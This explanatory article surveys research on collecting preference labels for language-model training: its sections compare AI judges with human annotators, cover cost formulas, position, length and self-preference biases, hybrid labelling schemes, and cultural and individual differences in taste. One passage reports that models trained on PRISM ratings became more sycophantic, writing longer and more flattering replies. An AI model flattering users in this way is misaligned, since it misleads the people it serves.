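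However, choosing close pairs can waste labels, because the formula gives its highest score to a pair that people choose between at random, and more labels on that pair will teach the model nothing. A team should therefore include some randomly chosen pairs and stop buying labels for a pair when repeated judgments split about evenly.

Adaptive selection also takes time, because each round depends on the results of the last. If each of the 100 items appears once per round, 2,500 comparisons take 50 rounds. A vendor that delivers weekly batches would complete only six rounds in a typical contract. Random pairs don't require this wait, because a team can prepare them all before the work begins.

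### Choosing which answers experts should check

Choosing carefully which answers experts label can also reduce the cost of checking an AI judge against them. Unell and colleagues have several other AI models score every answer and measure how well the judge agrees with those models. They then draw 20 random samples of answers, each as large as they can afford to have experts label. They pick the sample in which the judge's agreement with the other models is closest to its agreement across the full set, and send only those answers to the experts.

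Across 15 sets of human ratings, this matched the accuracy of random sampling with 32.5% fewer expert labels on average. In a medical example, 25 labels did the work of 50. At five minutes per label and $500 an hour, the saving was

(50 − 25) × (5 / 60) × $500 = $1,041.67

The benefit is less dependable for a single project. In individual trials, the method gave a more accurate estimate than random sampling only 54% of the time, and its advantage had largely disappeared by 50 labels. The method also relies on the AI models disagreeing with the judge roughly where people do. If the models all miss the same kind of judge error, the chosen sample may look representative but fail to capture that error.

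## When can an AI judge do the labelling instead?

An AI judge can replace an annotator if it agrees with people about as often as they agree with one another and doesn't keep making the same kind of mistake. About 100 pairs are enough to test its agreement with people. Repeated mistakes are harder to find, because a judge can do well on average and still get one kind of pair wrong every time.

### How an AI judge labels a pair

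The judge follows a written prompt. *RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) includes a typical one, which contains a task description, the criteria, the user's request and two responses marked A and B. For Anthropic's 2022 dataset, the criteria are helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, each with a one-sentence definition. The judge writes a short rationale and then must choose A or B, even if the two seem equal. The prompt can also include a few pairs that people have already labelled.

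The criteria given to an AI judge serve as its annotation guidelines. Anthropic's 2022 paper *Constitutional AI* describes a training method in which a model's judgments, based on written principles, replaced human labels about harm. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, that paper also introduced the term RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback). A developer who changes a principle can have the judge relabel everything, whereas human annotators would need new instructions and more paid hours.

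Judges can favour a response because of its position, so many projects show the judge each pair twice, swapping the order the second time. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), which used GPT-5.1 as its judge, counted a win only if the same answer won both times, and counted the pair as a tie otherwise.

A developer can also ask a judge the same question several times and take the majority vote. This removes only random variation, and many judges have little of it. When Casu and colleagues asked six judges the same questions twice, the share of verdicts that stayed the same ranged from 81% (Claude Haiku 4.5) to 97% (DiffusionGemma).

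In *PRIMEAPE*, Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) found that majority votes among five, nine or twelve judges did no better than the best single judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. Votes from different models should in theory help more, because the models may make different mistakes.

### What AI labels cost

In an early cost comparison, *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee et al., 2023) estimated that an AI label cost $0.06 and a human label $0.67. The human figure was based on a labelling service that charged 11 cents per 50 words. The estimates left out the cost of training annotators, hiring experts and setting up the AI judge.

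*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective*, a 2026 review, concludes from early tests that AI feedback can match human feedback on tasks such as summarisation and dialogue. But adding AI labels to human ones didn't help in Lee and colleagues' experiment, where a model trained on both beat a baseline 71% of the time, compared with 74% for a model trained on human labels alone.

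Human labels today can cost much more than $0.67. Mikhailov and colleagues paid annotators an average of $25 an hour to judge each pair on five criteria and write a reason for each judgement. Each pair took 12 minutes, so it cost $5 in pay.

The price of an AI label depends on how much text the judge reads and writes. Providers charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word:

cost per label = number of calls × (tokens read × reading price + tokens written × writing price)

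Suppose a provider charges $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. A judge that reads 1,500 tokens and writes 300 costs 1.5 cents per call. Calling it three times with the responses in each order costs 9 cents, about a fortieth of the $3.75 for a human label in the general chat example. Long documents or reasoning would raise the price, but for ordinary chat the choice between people and AI judges depends mainly on quality.

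### Comparing the judge with another person

People comparing the same responses typically agree about 70% of the time, so an AI judge should be measured against that rate rather than against perfect agreement. A judge that matches people 70% of the time does about as well as another person would, and the other 30% should not be counted as failures.

Casu and colleagues scored their judges this way. The best one, DiffusionGemma, had a chance-corrected agreement of 0.32 with five annotators. This was within the human range, as each annotator's agreement with the other four was between 0.30 and 0.41.

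The alternative annotator test, which Calderon and colleagues published in 2025, turns this comparison into a formal decision. It holds out each annotator in turn and checks whether the judge agrees with the remaining annotators about as well as the held-out person does. Take Ann, Ben and Cal, who labelled 100 pairs in the earlier example, and suppose that a judge agrees with Ann on 70 pairs and with Ben and Cal on 64 each:

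| Person held out | That person's average agreement with the other two | The judge's average agreement with the same two |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | 66% | 64% |
| Ben | 62% | 67% |
| Cal | 62% | 67% |

The judge does better than Ben and Cal and slightly worse than Ann. The test allows a small shortfall because AI labels are much cheaper, and it also checks whether the differences could be due to chance.

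It requires the same annotators to label every item, which rarely happens in large preference datasets. Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *ALTRA-TEST*, remove this requirement. Their version works as follows:

1. Draw a random sample of the labelled items, allowing repeats.
2. Draw three human labels for each item and calculate Krippendorff's alpha for the sample.
3. Replace one of the three labels with the judge's and calculate alpha again.
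4. Check whether the second alpha is high enough, using the formula below.
5. Repeat the process 300 times. The judge passes if it succeeds in at least 95% of the repetitions.

The requirement in step 4 is

alpha with the judge > human alpha − 0.1 × (1 − human alpha)

The panel with the judge needs an alpha above 0.34 when people have an alpha of 0.40, and above 0.89 when they have 0.90. The test therefore allows a larger drop in alpha on tasks where people disagree more.

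### Why a random judge can pass

This leniency becomes a problem when people barely agree. Three annotators form three pairs. Replacing one with a random judge leaves one pair intact and reduces agreement in the other two to chance, so alpha falls to about a third of its value.

With a human alpha of 0.40, a random judge would lower the panel's alpha to about 0.13, far below the required 0.34. With a human alpha of 0.06, it would lower the panel's alpha to 0.02, which passes because the requirement is now −0.03. A random judge would meet the requirement when human alpha is below about 0.13, but the real limit is slightly lower because the judge must succeed in 95% of the repetitions. In Omar and colleagues' simulations, a random judge passed only when human alpha was below 0.1.

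They recommend using the test only when human alpha is at least 0.2. Many preference tasks fall below that, including most of the datasets in their study where people chose between AI outputs. The persuasive arguments in *STATe-of-Thoughts* do too, with an alpha of 0.12. When alpha is this low, an AI judge that passes the test mostly shows that the human annotators agreed little with each other.

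### Which judges pass

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. The judges passed in 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations, or 95 when each used its best prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of 20 datasets and GPT-5.6 Terra on 8 of 17.

Whether a judge passed depended more on the task than on which judge it was. Every judge passed on a dataset of restaurant reviews, and none passed on one about persuasion. On MultiPref, the closest of these datasets to ordinary chatbot labelling, the human annotators had an alpha of 0.28. Replacing one of them with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.33, while the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B lowered it to 0.12. By the same arithmetic as for the random judge, Gemini's alpha with each annotator was about 0.36, so it agreed with them more than they agreed with one another.

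One image dataset had known correct answers, which allowed a check on the test itself. Eight of the nine combinations of judge and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate combinations did.

About 100 items were often enough. Three human labels for each item would cost about $1,125 in total at the general chat rate and $27,000 at the expert rate. A team that would otherwise buy tens of thousands of human labels can easily justify the expense.

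A judge that passes with a mixed group of annotators may still fail with some of the demographic groups in it. Four judges passed on DICES-350, a dataset of safety judgments about chatbot conversations. When Omar and colleagues tested the judges on 13 demographic groups separately, three of the four failed with Latinx annotators.

### Position and length

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-5-mini, GPT-OSS-120b and DeepSeek-V3.1 as judges on a deliberately hard task. The judges compared summaries of 200 *Guardian* science articles, and the summaries of each article were close to paraphrases of one another. When the judges had to pick a winner, swapping the order of the summaries reversed the choice in anywhere from 24% of pairs (GPT-OSS-120b) to 53% (DeepSeek-V3.1). The judges mostly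 favoured whichever summary was next to the article in the prompt.

A simplified calculation shows why it helps to ask the judge about each pair in both orders. If the judge's choice depends on position in 53% of pairs and the developer asks only once, in random order, 53% of the labels are random. Even if all the others are right, 1,000 labels are then only about as informative as 220 error-free ones (1,000 × 0.47²). Asking in both orders and dropping the pairs where the choice changes leaves 470 correct labels, for an extra cent or two per pair.

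Letting the judge call a tie and having it reflect on each criterion separately reduced disagreement between the two orders by 44–65%. Order also seems to matter less when the candidates differ more. In *AgentLens* (2026), which compares coding agents, swapping the order didn't change which agent came out ahead on any of five measures, even for two closely matched agents.

Length also had a strong effect in Zarei and colleagues' study. The longer summary won 74% of decided comparisons at first, but only 57% after the researchers made the summaries nearly equal in length.

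A preference for longer answers may be justified, so human choices are a useful baseline. Mikhailov and colleagues found that ten of their twelve AI judges chose the longer response more often than people did. Most of those judges date from 2024 and 2025. Newer models still rank longer answers higher, but there is less evidence on whether people would do the same. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), doubling the length of a medical answer was associated with a rise of 1.3 places in a ranking of eight.

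### Do judges prefer their own answers?

Ansari and colleagues had eight models answer 620 questions from doctors, then had each model rank all eight answers without seeing which model wrote each one. To separate self-preference from quality, they compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it.

All eight judges placed their own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average. Each place in the ranking is one more win in seven head-to-head comparisons, so the results convert into approximate win rates:

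| Model | Wins for its answers when it is the judge | Wins when the other seven models judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 90% | 48% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 94% | 62% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 74% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99% | 86% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 19% | 14% |

Claude Opus 5 almost always chose its own answers, but most other judges almost always chose them too, so its high win rate was mostly deserved. The other models' choices did not support GPT-5.6 Sol's high win rate. Sol's choices could still be right and the other models' wrong, because the physicians' review was incomplete.

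Hiding the authors' names did not reduce the judges' bias toward their own work, which averaged 1.24 places with names hidden and 1.15 with names shown. Removing the grading criteria also made little difference. The judges probably respond to familiar style or reasoning rather than to their own names.

Self-preference can be much smaller in other settings. *AgentLens* compared GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 as coding agents and used each model as a judge. Changing the judge moved the average score by about 4% of the scale, and both judges preferred the GPT-5.5 agent overall. Half of the self-preference came from one subjective measure, how pleasant the agent was to work with.

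In on-policy training data, both responses come from the same model, so a judge can't favour its own answer over another model's, but it can still favour the response that sounds more like its own writing. A model trained on those labels would gradually pick up the judge's style, whether or not users like it.

### Which pairs should people label?

Several systems use AI judges for most of the labelling and save people for the pairs where human labels help most. *Hybrid preferences* (Miranda, 2024) describes one from the research institute Ai2. For the MultiPref dataset, the researchers collected labels from both people and GPT-4 on more than 10,000 pairs. They then trained reward models on different mixtures of human and GPT-4 labels and scored each model on RewardBench.

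A simple regression fitted to these results predicts a mixture's score from the kinds of pairs that people labelled, such as those with long prompts or similar responses. The system can therefore compare many possible mixtures without training a reward model for each, and choose the one with the highest predicted score. On MultiPref, a mixture with about 37% human labels beat one with only human labels.

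Human labels helped most on prompts that were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns. Miranda suggests that simple pairs don't need a person and that very complex ones may be as hard for people as for an AI judge. These findings are based on GPT-4, so a current judge might need help with different pairs. The method also optimises for a single benchmark, RewardBench, and higher scores on it don't reliably carry over to other tests.

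Xu and colleagues instead look for the judge's likely mistakes. GPT-4o labels every pair, and a reward model learns from those labels. The reward model will usually pick up the main pattern in the labels but not every exception. For each pair, the system then calculates

gap = score of the response the judge chose − score of the response it rejected

A large positive gap suggests the judge was right. A large negative gap means the label contradicts the general pattern, so the system flips it automatically. People start with the pairs next to that group, where the gap is low but the right answer is less clear. The next reward model trains on the human labels, repeated four times to give them more weight, and on the AI labels that look most reliable. The cycle then repeats.

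On Anthropic's data, this raised accuracy from 74.7% to 89.6% with human labels for 6% of the pairs. Without the extra weight and the filtering, five rounds of human labels raised accuracy by less than one point. A few thousand corrections can easily have little effect when they are mixed with a much larger number of AI labels.

The researchers also trained language models with DPO on each set of labels, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet compared the results with a model that had only learned to imitate good answers:

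| Labels | Win rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% |
| GPT-4o, with 6% human labels on random pairs | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o, with 6% human labels on targeted pairs | 58.1% |
| Original human labels for every pair | 51.0% |
| "Human" labels after correction by a reward model | 55.7% |

No new annotators took part in the experiment. The "human" corrections came from the existing dataset, after a reward model had flipped the 25% of labels it disagreed with. Accuracy was also measured against these altered labels. The experiment is good evidence that targeted corrections work better than random ones. But labels altered by one reward model are easier for another to learn, so real annotators would probably have to label more than 6% of the pairs to get the same result.

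### Using human labels to guide the judge

Human labels can also teach the judge what people want. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used this approach on 40 million pairs from public datasets, far more than people could check.

They began with a small set of human-checked labels and trained a reward model on AI labels. Whenever the reward model got a human-checked pair wrong, the system looked for up to eight similar pairs that still needed labels. It looked for fewer if the reward model was right, and the number depended on the probability p that it gave to the human choice:

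number of similar pairs = 8 × (1 − p), rounded up

If p was 0.75, the system fetched two new pairs. A group of AI judges then labelled the new pairs. Each prompt included, as examples, similar pairs that people had already labelled. Eight rounds produced about a million pairs.

The rest of the process was automated. If the reward model agreed with a pair's existing label, the system kept the label. Otherwise the AI judges decided, again using human examples. A second reward model, trained only on human-checked labels, filtered the pairs further. About 26 million pairs remained.

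An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on them averaged 85.8 across seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Adding discarded pairs with their labels flipped raised the average to 88.6. Flipping labels mostly hurt results in Yeh and Li's cleaning experiments, so whether it helps seems to depend on how reliably a system identifies the wrong labels.

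Liu and colleagues also tested parts of the process separately, using only the first round. Filtering the data with AI judges alone raised the average score by just 0.1 points. Filtering by people gave the largest improvement, 2.3 points over the starting model. Human-labelled examples improved the AI judges' filtering by 0.9 points.

This looks like a clear win for people, but a second experiment compared three ways for people to do the work:

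| What the annotators had | Average score of the reward model |
|---|---|
| Starting model, before any new labels | 71.0 |
| The conversation and the two responses | 71.4 |
| The same, plus AI-written notes on how to judge that pair | 72.1 |
| The same, plus search engines, chatbots and other tools | 74.2 |

People working unaided added only 0.4 points. That could be chance, because the three sets of pairs already gave results up to 0.6 points apart before the experiment. The large gain came when annotators could look up facts, have a chatbot run code and consult other models, as long as they made the final decision themselves. NVIDIA, by contrast, banned chatbots from its annotation work to keep the judgments human.

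The comparison doesn't separate the person's contribution from that of the tools, which a current AI judge can also use. The researchers suggest that weak judges may explain the gain of only 0.1 points. The result is a reason to check AI labels, but it doesn't show that today's judges add nothing.

### Are people needed only for calibration?

*Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) makes a strong case for using people mainly to check and guide AI judges. Thirteen models and three PhD students followed the same written rules to classify texts from 14 political science studies. All the models except an older one agreed with the students about as well as the students agreed with one another, while crowdworkers did worse.

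The models also tended to disagree with one another on the texts that divided the students, and clearer rules increased agreement within both groups. Nakamura and colleagues therefore recommend that people write the rules, try them on a small random sample, and then review the cases where models disagree. They see little reason to prefer careful human labels for their quality alone.

Their tasks were yes-or-no questions with written definitions, such as whether a text is about a particular topic. Preferences are harder to define. The students were also the study's authors, so they were probably more careful than most paid annotators.

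The argument against AI labels is that they pass the judge's preferences on to the next model. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has high noise and low bias, while AI feedback has low noise and high bias. "Low bias" understates human bias, since people also reward length and a confident tone. But a quirk is less likely to affect the entire dataset when many annotators label it than when a single judge does.

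An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose that people are right 75.5% of the time and make random mistakes. An AI judge is right on 85% of pairs but always wrong on the other 15%, where the better answer is short and plain. Two people agree with each other 63% of the time. The judge agrees with a person

0.85 × 0.755 + 0.15 × 0.245 = 68%

of the time. The judge looks better than another person and could pass the alternative annotator test. Yet a model trained on its labels will learn to avoid short, plain answers even when they are best. More labels from the judge won't correct this, as they would with people's random mistakes.

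Calibration can reveal this problem, but only if the team separates the results by length, because the overall agreement rate looks excellent. People would contradict the judge on about three in four of the pairs where it is always wrong, so 20 such pairs would make the fault obvious. A random sample of 100 pairs would contain about 15 of them.

If AI judges all share a bias, having humans review only the pairs on which the judges disagree would miss the errors that bias causes. The judges would all misjudge the short, plain answers in the same way. Some human labels should therefore go to randomly chosen pairs, even if labelling the disagreements seems to offer better value.

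An AI judge's known bias is easier to correct when measuring a model than when training one. Suppose the judge says a new model wins 60% of 10,000 comparisons. People also label a random 500 of these, and in that sample the new model wins 61% according to the judge but 54% according to people. Subtracting the seven-point difference from 60% gives an estimate of 53% for the full set. This corrects the overall win rate but doesn't show which individual labels are wrong, which is what has to be known to correct them for training.

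Lambert advises newcomers to try AI feedback first and expects larger operations to add human data later. This is sensible for tasks with clear criteria, where a team can test the judge and correct its instructions. Using people only for calibration is riskier when the criteria are in doubt, because the judge's own preferences will then consistently shape the labels for every pair.

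## When do taste and culture call for human comparisons?

No written criteria settle whether a story is moving or a joke is funny, so a developer can't fix an AI judge's taste just by correcting its instructions. People have to supply the taste. Which people depends on how preferences vary:

| How taste varies | Invented example | Human data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Most people share it | A joke that lands against one that explains its own punchline | Choices from a sample of people |
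| It differs between groups | Formal or familiar wording in a letter to a stranger | Choices from a sample of each group |
| It is one person's own | How much botany to put in an answer about roses | That person's own choices |

These cases can produce the same overall agreement rate. Suppose 80% of one group prefers formal answers and 80% of another, equally large group prefers casual ones. Two people from the same group will agree on 68% of pairs (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), but two from different groups will agree on only 32%. Agreement across the whole sample is 50%, the same as guessing would produce. A developer who saw only that figure might conclude that nobody had a preference, although both groups have a clear one. To detect this split, the developer has to compare agreement within groups with agreement between them.

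### Stories, poems and jokes

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) took its labels from a Reddit forum where people post stories written to a shared prompt and vote for the ones they like. A story counted as preferred over another for the same prompt if it had at least 25% more votes and was posted later, so that it couldn't win just by being visible for longer. Longer stories won 65% of these pairs, so the researchers removed pairs until length no longer favoured either side. That left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 for testing.

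| Judge | Agreement with Reddit votes |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, as released | 58% |
| GPT-4.1, as released | 70% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as released | 73% |
| Best reward model trained to write its reasoning first | 72–74% |
| Best reward models trained without written reasoning | 78% |

Careful selection of pairs mattered more than their number. A small reward model trained on about a million pairs without the length correction reached only 70% and strongly preferred longer stories. Without the rule about posting order, it reached 65%.

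All of these stories came from Reddit users. To test AI-written ones, Fein and colleagues had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write stories for 40 of the prompts, and a trained reward model picked the best and worst of 64 stories for each prompt. Crowdworkers preferred the model's best story 57% of the time and its worst 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance. Even allowing for disagreement among the crowdworkers, 57% is a small advantage for the best story over the worst.

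*Beyond Correctness* (2025), from ByteDance, found a similar problem with AI-written texts. Its benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, contains 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs. The researchers removed texts with serious errors of grammar or fact and avoided large differences in length. Trained evaluators then scored the remaining texts for creativity, style and emotional effect. With those errors removed, four standard reward models picked the evaluators' favourite 52.7% of the time on average, and 14 AI judges did so 53.9% of the time.

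Of the three reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing, only one reached the much better score of 81.8% that the paper highlights for this type, and only in English. It scored 73.3% in Chinese, while the other two scored between 50% and 63%. Written reasoning also lowered accuracy in LitBench, so it doesn't reliably improve results.

The differences between genres are harder to interpret. On Chinese poetry, the four standard models scored 18.2%, 54.5%, 63.6% and 81.8%, which the researchers take as a sign of instability. These scores match 2, 6, 7 and 9 correct answers out of 11. On 11 pairs, coin flips would get at least 8 right or at least 8 wrong almost a quarter of the time. On humour, the same models scored 40–54% in Chinese and 52–65% in English. Two of the models also have almost identical English scores in every genre, which may be a copying error.

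These judges date from 2025, and newer ones may do better. Researchers still use both benchmarks. *EnGRICH* (2026) tests reward models on LitBench, and *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reuses 263 pairs from WritingPreferenceBench.

A more recent comparison suggests that part of the problem is a bias towards AI prose. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), people and an AI judge scored stories without knowing which ones a person had written. The judge's scores differed significantly from people's on all 11 dimensions of creativity, and the judge strongly favoured the AI-written stories. A model trained on such labels would probably learn to write more like an AI, regardless of what readers prefer.

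Automatic scores for music have a similar weakness. Kim and colleagues cite earlier studies in which these scores matched listeners' preferences only imperfectly, and they consider listening tests the gold standard. Such tests routinely cost hundreds or thousands of dollars.

### Persuasion: a judge that predicted the crowd

AI judges did better on persuasive writing. For *STATe-of-Thoughts*, 288 people compared arguments for banning single-use plastics. Each person judged ten pairs from a pool of 50, so about 58 people saw each pair. Two people judging the same pair agreed only 56% of the time, but GPT-5-mini chose the same argument as the majority on 72% of pairs.

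The two figures measure different things, because a majority is easier to match than one person. If every pair was equally lopsided, 56% agreement implies that 67.3% of people favoured the more popular argument. One person would therefore match the majority about 67% of the time, or less if some pairs were more lopsided than others. The judge's 72% is only about five points higher. Its agreement with a randomly chosen person would be

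0.72 × 0.673 + 0.28 × 0.327 = 58%

compared with 56% between two people. In the alternative annotator test, the judge matched the remaining participants at least as well as the held-out person did 84% of the time.

So GPT-5-mini was about as good as one more participant, and perhaps slightly better. The study covered one topic and one judge, and with 50 pairs the 95% interval around 72% is about 60% to 84%. Participants also said which argument was more persuasive, which isn't the same as changing their minds.

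The result shows that low agreement between individuals is no reason to rule out an AI judge when the goal is to please the average reader. Individual quirks largely cancel out in a majority, and the shared preference that remains may be predictable. But the result is not a good reason to trust the same judge with fiction, where the tests above went badly.

### When groups want different things

Experts and lay readers can disagree about which of two texts is better. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), 28 writers who had or were studying for a master's degree in fine arts competed against three AI models to imitate 50 acclaimed authors. Judges compared the results without knowing who had written them. When the models had only prompts to work from, 28 expert judges preferred the human writing 82.7% of the time. After the researchers trained the models on an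 author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI writing 62% of the time. The 131 lay judges consistently preferred the AI writing.

A company that hired only lay annotators would have concluded that ordinary prompting already produced better writing than trained writers did, and would have missed how much room for improvement expert annotators saw. Each group is right about its own taste, so the choice of annotators depends on who will read the text.

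*The Reader is the Metric* (2025) found a related split among readers in five earlier datasets. It estimated which features of a text best predicted each reader's preferences, then sorted readers into two clusters without using their backgrounds. General readers mostly fell into one cluster and literary experts into the other, with literature students spread across both. But the clusters also line up with which dataset each reader came from, so differences in the texts or the instructions could account for part of the split.

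*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) is one of two public datasets that cover differences between countries and cultures. Its participants were 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers from 75 countries, including samples matched to the census in the UK and the US. They filled in a survey about themselves, then talked to chatbots about their values, a controversial subject, or anything they liked. They rated up to four replies to each opening message, without guidelines on what made a reply good. Despite the number of countries, the group was disproportionately white and Western.

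Meta's Community Alignment dataset contains about 233,000 comparisons by representative samples of people in five countries. According to *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), 66% of the comparisons are in languages other than English, including Italian, French, Portuguese and Hindi. At least ten people judged responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can compare their choices directly.

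The Meta researchers also changed how they produced the responses, deliberately making those in each set differ from one another. Chatbots tend to give similar answers when asked the same question repeatedly. If every answer takes the same view of, say, caring for elderly parents, annotators who hold another view can't express it by choosing, so recruiting a diverse group of them achieves little.

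Choices in PRISM varied a lot, but demographic categories explained little of the variation. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, tried to predict which replies people would rate higher. Adding the raters' demographics and experience with AI made the predictions worse by 0.55 percentage points. The subject of the conversation had a clearer effect. Longer replies got higher ratings overall, and length mattered more when the subject was controversial.

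Culture may still matter. PRISM participants all wrote in English, and the researchers told the chatbots to keep replies under 50 words, which leaves little room for differences in manner. But the finding is a reason not to assume that people of the same nationality or age share the same taste. Where people volunteer their judgments may matter as much as either. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) cite an analysis in which Reddit users liked informal replies and PRISM participants disliked them. LitBench's labels may likewise reflect the taste of Reddit's readers more than that of readers in general.

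### How averaging can fail a minority

Even a representative sample can produce a model that suits only the majority. Take 60 people in group A and 40 in group B, and suppose that we could measure how satisfied each group would be with three styles of answer, from 0 to 10:

| Style | Group A (60 people) | Group B (40 people) | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 9 | 2 | 6.2 |
| Neutral | 8 | 8 | 8.0 |
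| Casual | 2 | 9 | 4.8 |

Everyone is happy with the neutral style, but it loses to formal by 60 to 40 because the 60 people in group A choose formal and the 40 in group B choose neutral. Formal beats casual by the same margin. A reward model trained on the pooled choices will score formal highest, and a language model trained on those scores will write formally for everyone, including the 40 people who dislike it.

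More labels from the same mixture of people won't help, because the 60–40 split is accurate. Changing the mixture could make things worse. If group B supplied 55% of the labels, the casual style would win instead, and group A would get the style it dislikes.

The choices don't show how much people care. Group A loses only one point with the neutral style, while group B loses six with the formal one. Asking annotators how strong each preference is would recover some of this information. A developer should also record which group each label came from and report results for each group separately. The developer can then look for a response that every group accepts, or train the model to adapt to the user. The developer should also check an AI judge separately for each group, as Omar and colleagues' results on safety judgments showed.

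### Predicting one person's choices

In *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, Jia, Song and colleagues (2025) examined 10,794 Arena votes on creative and everyday requests that didn't depend on technical accuracy. Users picked a winner in 79% of cases, but when two annotators reread 50 of the pairs, they found both answers acceptable more than 92% of the time.

The researchers then had GPT-4o suggest criteria that would favour each answer. The criteria that favoured winning answers did not form a separate group from those that favoured losing ones, since one user wanted detail and another brevity. The best of seven reward models predicted 69% of the users' choices, compared with 84% on RewardBench 2, where more questions have right answers.

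One might expect a model that knows the individual to do much better. Kirk and colleagues tested this by inviting 530 PRISM participants back after two years. Each person compared four models without knowing which was which. One model had learned from everyone's ratings in PRISM, and another had also learned a short numerical profile from that person's own ratings:

| Model | Share of first replies chosen as best | Rating, compared with the generic model |
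|---|---|---|
| Trained on everyone's ratings, with a personal profile | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Generic Llama model | 22.0% | 0 |
| Llama model given a written description of the person | 17.7% | −3.6 |

About three-quarters of the improvement in ratings came from training on data from other people as well as the participant. The personal profile added only 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. Training on a varied population didn't seem to make the results worse for individuals, perhaps because people mostly rewarded the same things.

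Their shared preferences were partly for longer, more flattering replies. The two trained models wrote longer replies and were more sycophantic. An extra 100 characters in the first reply was associated with 57% higher odds of being chosen. The model with the personal profile still had an advantage after correcting for length, but much of the penalty for written descriptions came from shorter replies. Kirk and colleagues used small models for that comparison and think personal descriptions probably work better with leading models.

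In a separate test, GPT-4o role-played each participant, ranking the models after reading the person's profile and their four conversations. Across all participants, its rankings were almost perfectly correlated with the human ones, but it named the individual's favourite only 40% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Participants' own ratings implied the same favourite as their rankings only 69% of the time, so GPT-4o's improvement over guessing was about a third of the improvement from using the person's own ratings.

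When GPT-4o held the conversations itself, its success rate fell to 32%, and it ranked the first-listed model best six times as often as the last-listed one. Its conversations were also blander than the real ones, with more about work–life balance and less about abortion or immigration. GPT-4o is now an old model, and newer simulations use much richer profiles. But a simulated user that predicts the average well can still predict individual people poorly.

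Chen and colleagues found the same difficulty in the original PRISM ratings. A model with no personal information put 65.8% of pairs in the right order. The most useful personal information raised this by 0.13 points, while switching to a better general model raised it by 1.11.

People do differ in taste, though. On the researchers' scale, the average reward for extra length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people. If those individual values follow a normal curve, about 9% of people would prefer shorter replies. These people are hard to identify because the median person had only six conversations. In simulations that matched the data, estimates from two halves of a person's conversations correlated at only 0.04. Under the standard formula relating a test's reliability to its length, a reasonably dependable estimate (a correlation of 0.7) would take roughly 150 ordinary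 conversations per person.

### Can people simply say what they want?

Writing an instruction takes less time than making 150 choices. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, compared the two approaches with 267 American adults. Participants chose between two lotteries 13 times, for instance between a sure sum and a chance of a larger one. They then wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them, with their earlier choices still on the screen. Finally, they made 13 new choices, which Claude Opus 4.5 tried to predict:

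| What the AI received | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| All 13 earlier choices | 74% |
| Instructions that an AI wrote from those choices | 73% |

Two earlier choices were enough to match the written instructions if they came from the harder questions. Two choices from easy questions, where most people choose alike, gave only 68%.

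AI-written instructions did almost as well as the choices, so the problem with people's own instructions was what they left out, not the use of words. People's instructions averaged 239 characters and the AI's 1,546. Participants also couldn't tell which method served them better. Excluding ties, 56% picked the more accurate agent, which could be chance. Choices worked better on average, but written instructions worked better for 28% of people.

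Stated preferences were less useful in the PRISM survey. Before talking to the chatbots, participants rated how important it was that an AI have qualities such as being factual, creative, safe and helpful. Chen and colleagues tried four ways of using these ratings to predict choices, and none detectably improved the predictions. One reason may be that nearly everyone wants the same qualities, which makes it hard to tell people apart by their ratings. Helpfulness averaged 90 out of 100 and factuality 89.

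People's priorities had some relation to their ratings. Those who cared more about creativity, for example, tended to give higher ratings to models that other participants found creative. But the priorities didn't predict how much someone would reward a longer reply, even though length was the strongest measured influence on ratings.

Concrete requests were more informative. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations rewarded length less in later ones. Even so, using these requests raised accuracy by only 0.13 points, perhaps because few people made them. The researchers' search found requests for shorter answers from 7% of participants and requests for longer ones from 24%, but it missed most indirect requests.

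Past choices helped with lotteries but hardly at all in PRISM, possibly because the tasks differ. A lottery consists of a few visible amounts and probabilities, and the new questions closely resembled the old ones. PRISM participants moved from one subject to another, and their preferences about answers on immigration may be of little use in predicting their preferences about answers on stress. Creative writing seems closer to PRISM. Chen and colleagues cite *LiteraryTaste*, in which 60 readers each judged 100 pairs of texts, and their stated reading tastes were of limited use in predicting their choices.

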